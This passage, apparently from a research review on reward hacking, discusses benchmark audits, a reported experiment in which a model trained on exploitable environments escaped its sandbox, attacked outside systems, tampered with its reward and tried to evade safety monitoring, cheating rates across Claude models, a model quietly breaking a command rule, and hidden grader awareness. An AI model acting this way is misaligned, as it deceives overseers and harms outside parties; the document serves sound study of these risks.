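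In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) cite the first audit as a reason to doubt that benchmark scores show general intelligence. They note that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro at its release, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, though they acknowledge that the Pro tasks were harder. The pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro has since risen to 80%. Exposure does inflate scores, but most of the faults in the first audit made models look worse than they were.

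The second audit also gives some support to the idea that capable models make better evaluators. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and AI agents then ran the tests, read the code and studied failed attempts. A researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks as broken. OpenAI argues that checks this deep were impractical at scale until recently.

Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken. Their findings differed most from those of the AI-assisted review, by the agents and researcher, on tests that were too lenient. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. These tests let a model pass without doing the work, so the AI-assisted review was weakest on the faults that matter most for reward hacking.

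### When a model learns to cheat in training

Cheating matters more if a model that learns it on one set of tasks also cheats on others. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic by training an Opus-sized model on 80 production training environments that they knew to be exploitable. They consider the result a plausible picture of a normal training run without Anthropic's efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking.

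The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to exploit the training tasks and then misbehaved in quite different settings. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The version it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

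Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving wouldn't earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. Ordinary behavioural tests therefore gave little indication that anything was wrong.

One of the simulations imitated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training plausibly contributes to such incidents. The comparison with the starting version supports this but doesn't isolate the cause, because Hacker-Opus had much more reinforcement learning as well as exploitable rewards. Training a third model for just as long on the same tasks, with the exploits removed, would separate the effects of these two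 differences.

Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to eliminate as models get smarter. They recommend searching for exploits in training environments and monitoring what models do there. They also recommend inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that an exploit is acceptable there, so that using it doesn't teach the model to disobey. This is meant to limit the consequences of cheating that the other two measures miss.

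### Cheating rates in successive models

If capability alone drove reward hacking, each new model would cheat more than the last. Anthropic has tested this with coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Even a more capable model can't solve them honestly, so the test is less likely than an ordinary benchmark to become obsolete as models improve. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, and those for Claude Opus 4.7 come from All Things How, a technology site.

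| Model, from least to most capable | Cheating rate with no warning | Cheating rate when told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The more capable models didn't cheat more, and they were much more likely to obey an instruction not to cheat. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per condition. If so, the fall from 45% to 37.5% is only three attempts and could easily be chance. The fall from 37.5% to 12.5% among models told not to cheat would be ten attempts, which is less likely to be chance.

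Results from impossible tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface support the same conclusion. *Reward Hacking* reports that Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time, and 3.8% when told not to cheat. Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time without the instruction and 31.6% with it.

For later models, the evidence is broader but less direct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unmentioned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a more capable successor, reports the best results so far on an automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic also found that its smaller Sonnet 5 was less aligned than its more capable recent models. These comparisons fit the view that more capable models better understand what people want. But Anthropic also changes its training methods between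 models, so the comparisons don't show that capability caused the improvement.

Opus 5 didn't improve on every measure. It ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5, another recent Anthropic model. It tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the internal uses that Anthropic monitored. In one case, it reasoned at length that a rule against using a certain command didn't apply, used the command to fetch a web page, and didn't tell the user. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a research institute that warns of risks from advanced AI, describes the same pattern more widely. AI agents often cheat, and sometimes refer to the instruction against cheating as they break it.

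A falling rate could also mean that models have become better at avoiding detection. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because it would have to rule out that they had learned to evade monitoring.

Anthropic's results give some grounds for this concern. Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how a grader would mark its work, although the effect on its behaviour seemed modest. Opus 5 was less likely than its predecessors to write that it suspected a test, but Anthropic examined its internal activity and found cases where it was aware of a grader without mentioning it.

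### Exploited scores and changed environments

In most of these findings, the score was exploited or faulty and the environment did not change. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, the rules governing the traffic and the virus were the same for small and large networks. METR's three estimates all use the same tasks. The faulty benchmark tests were wrong before any model attempted them.

Training exposure involves a distribution shift because models have seen many of the benchmark's problems but not a new customer's private code. A pass has therefore become a weaker sign that they can do unfamiliar work. Developers caused this shift by training on public software, and it can happen without a model searching for exploits.

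Hacker-Opus was also placed in new environments after training, and it kept cheating in them. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, except that the training reward was wrong as well. The researchers chose the new environments, so the model didn't cause the shift. An agent that attacks a real company changes its environment, since the company will repair the damage and strengthen its defences. But none of these results shows a more capable model gaining by making its users easier to please, which is the concern about training chatbots on user feedback.

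To test whether capability widens the gap, a developer would need to vary the model and the evaluator separately, as in the table of options at the start of this section. The developer would train several generations of models against evaluators built with each generation, using the same amount of computing power for every run. Experts who had no part in the training would then judge the finished work. If the argument from stronger search is right, the gap between the evaluator's score and the experts' judgement will grow with each generation of model while the evaluator stays fixed. The gap should shrink when the evaluator advances by a generation too, if the counter-argument is right.

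Each task would also need two versions, identical except for a known exploit in one of them. A model's results without the exploit would measure its honest ability, so the developer wouldn't have to decide how to count the cheating, as METR had to with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some tasks should have no honest solution, because a strong model might otherwise never need to cheat. The developer would also have to check the models' internal activity for signs that they had recognised the test.
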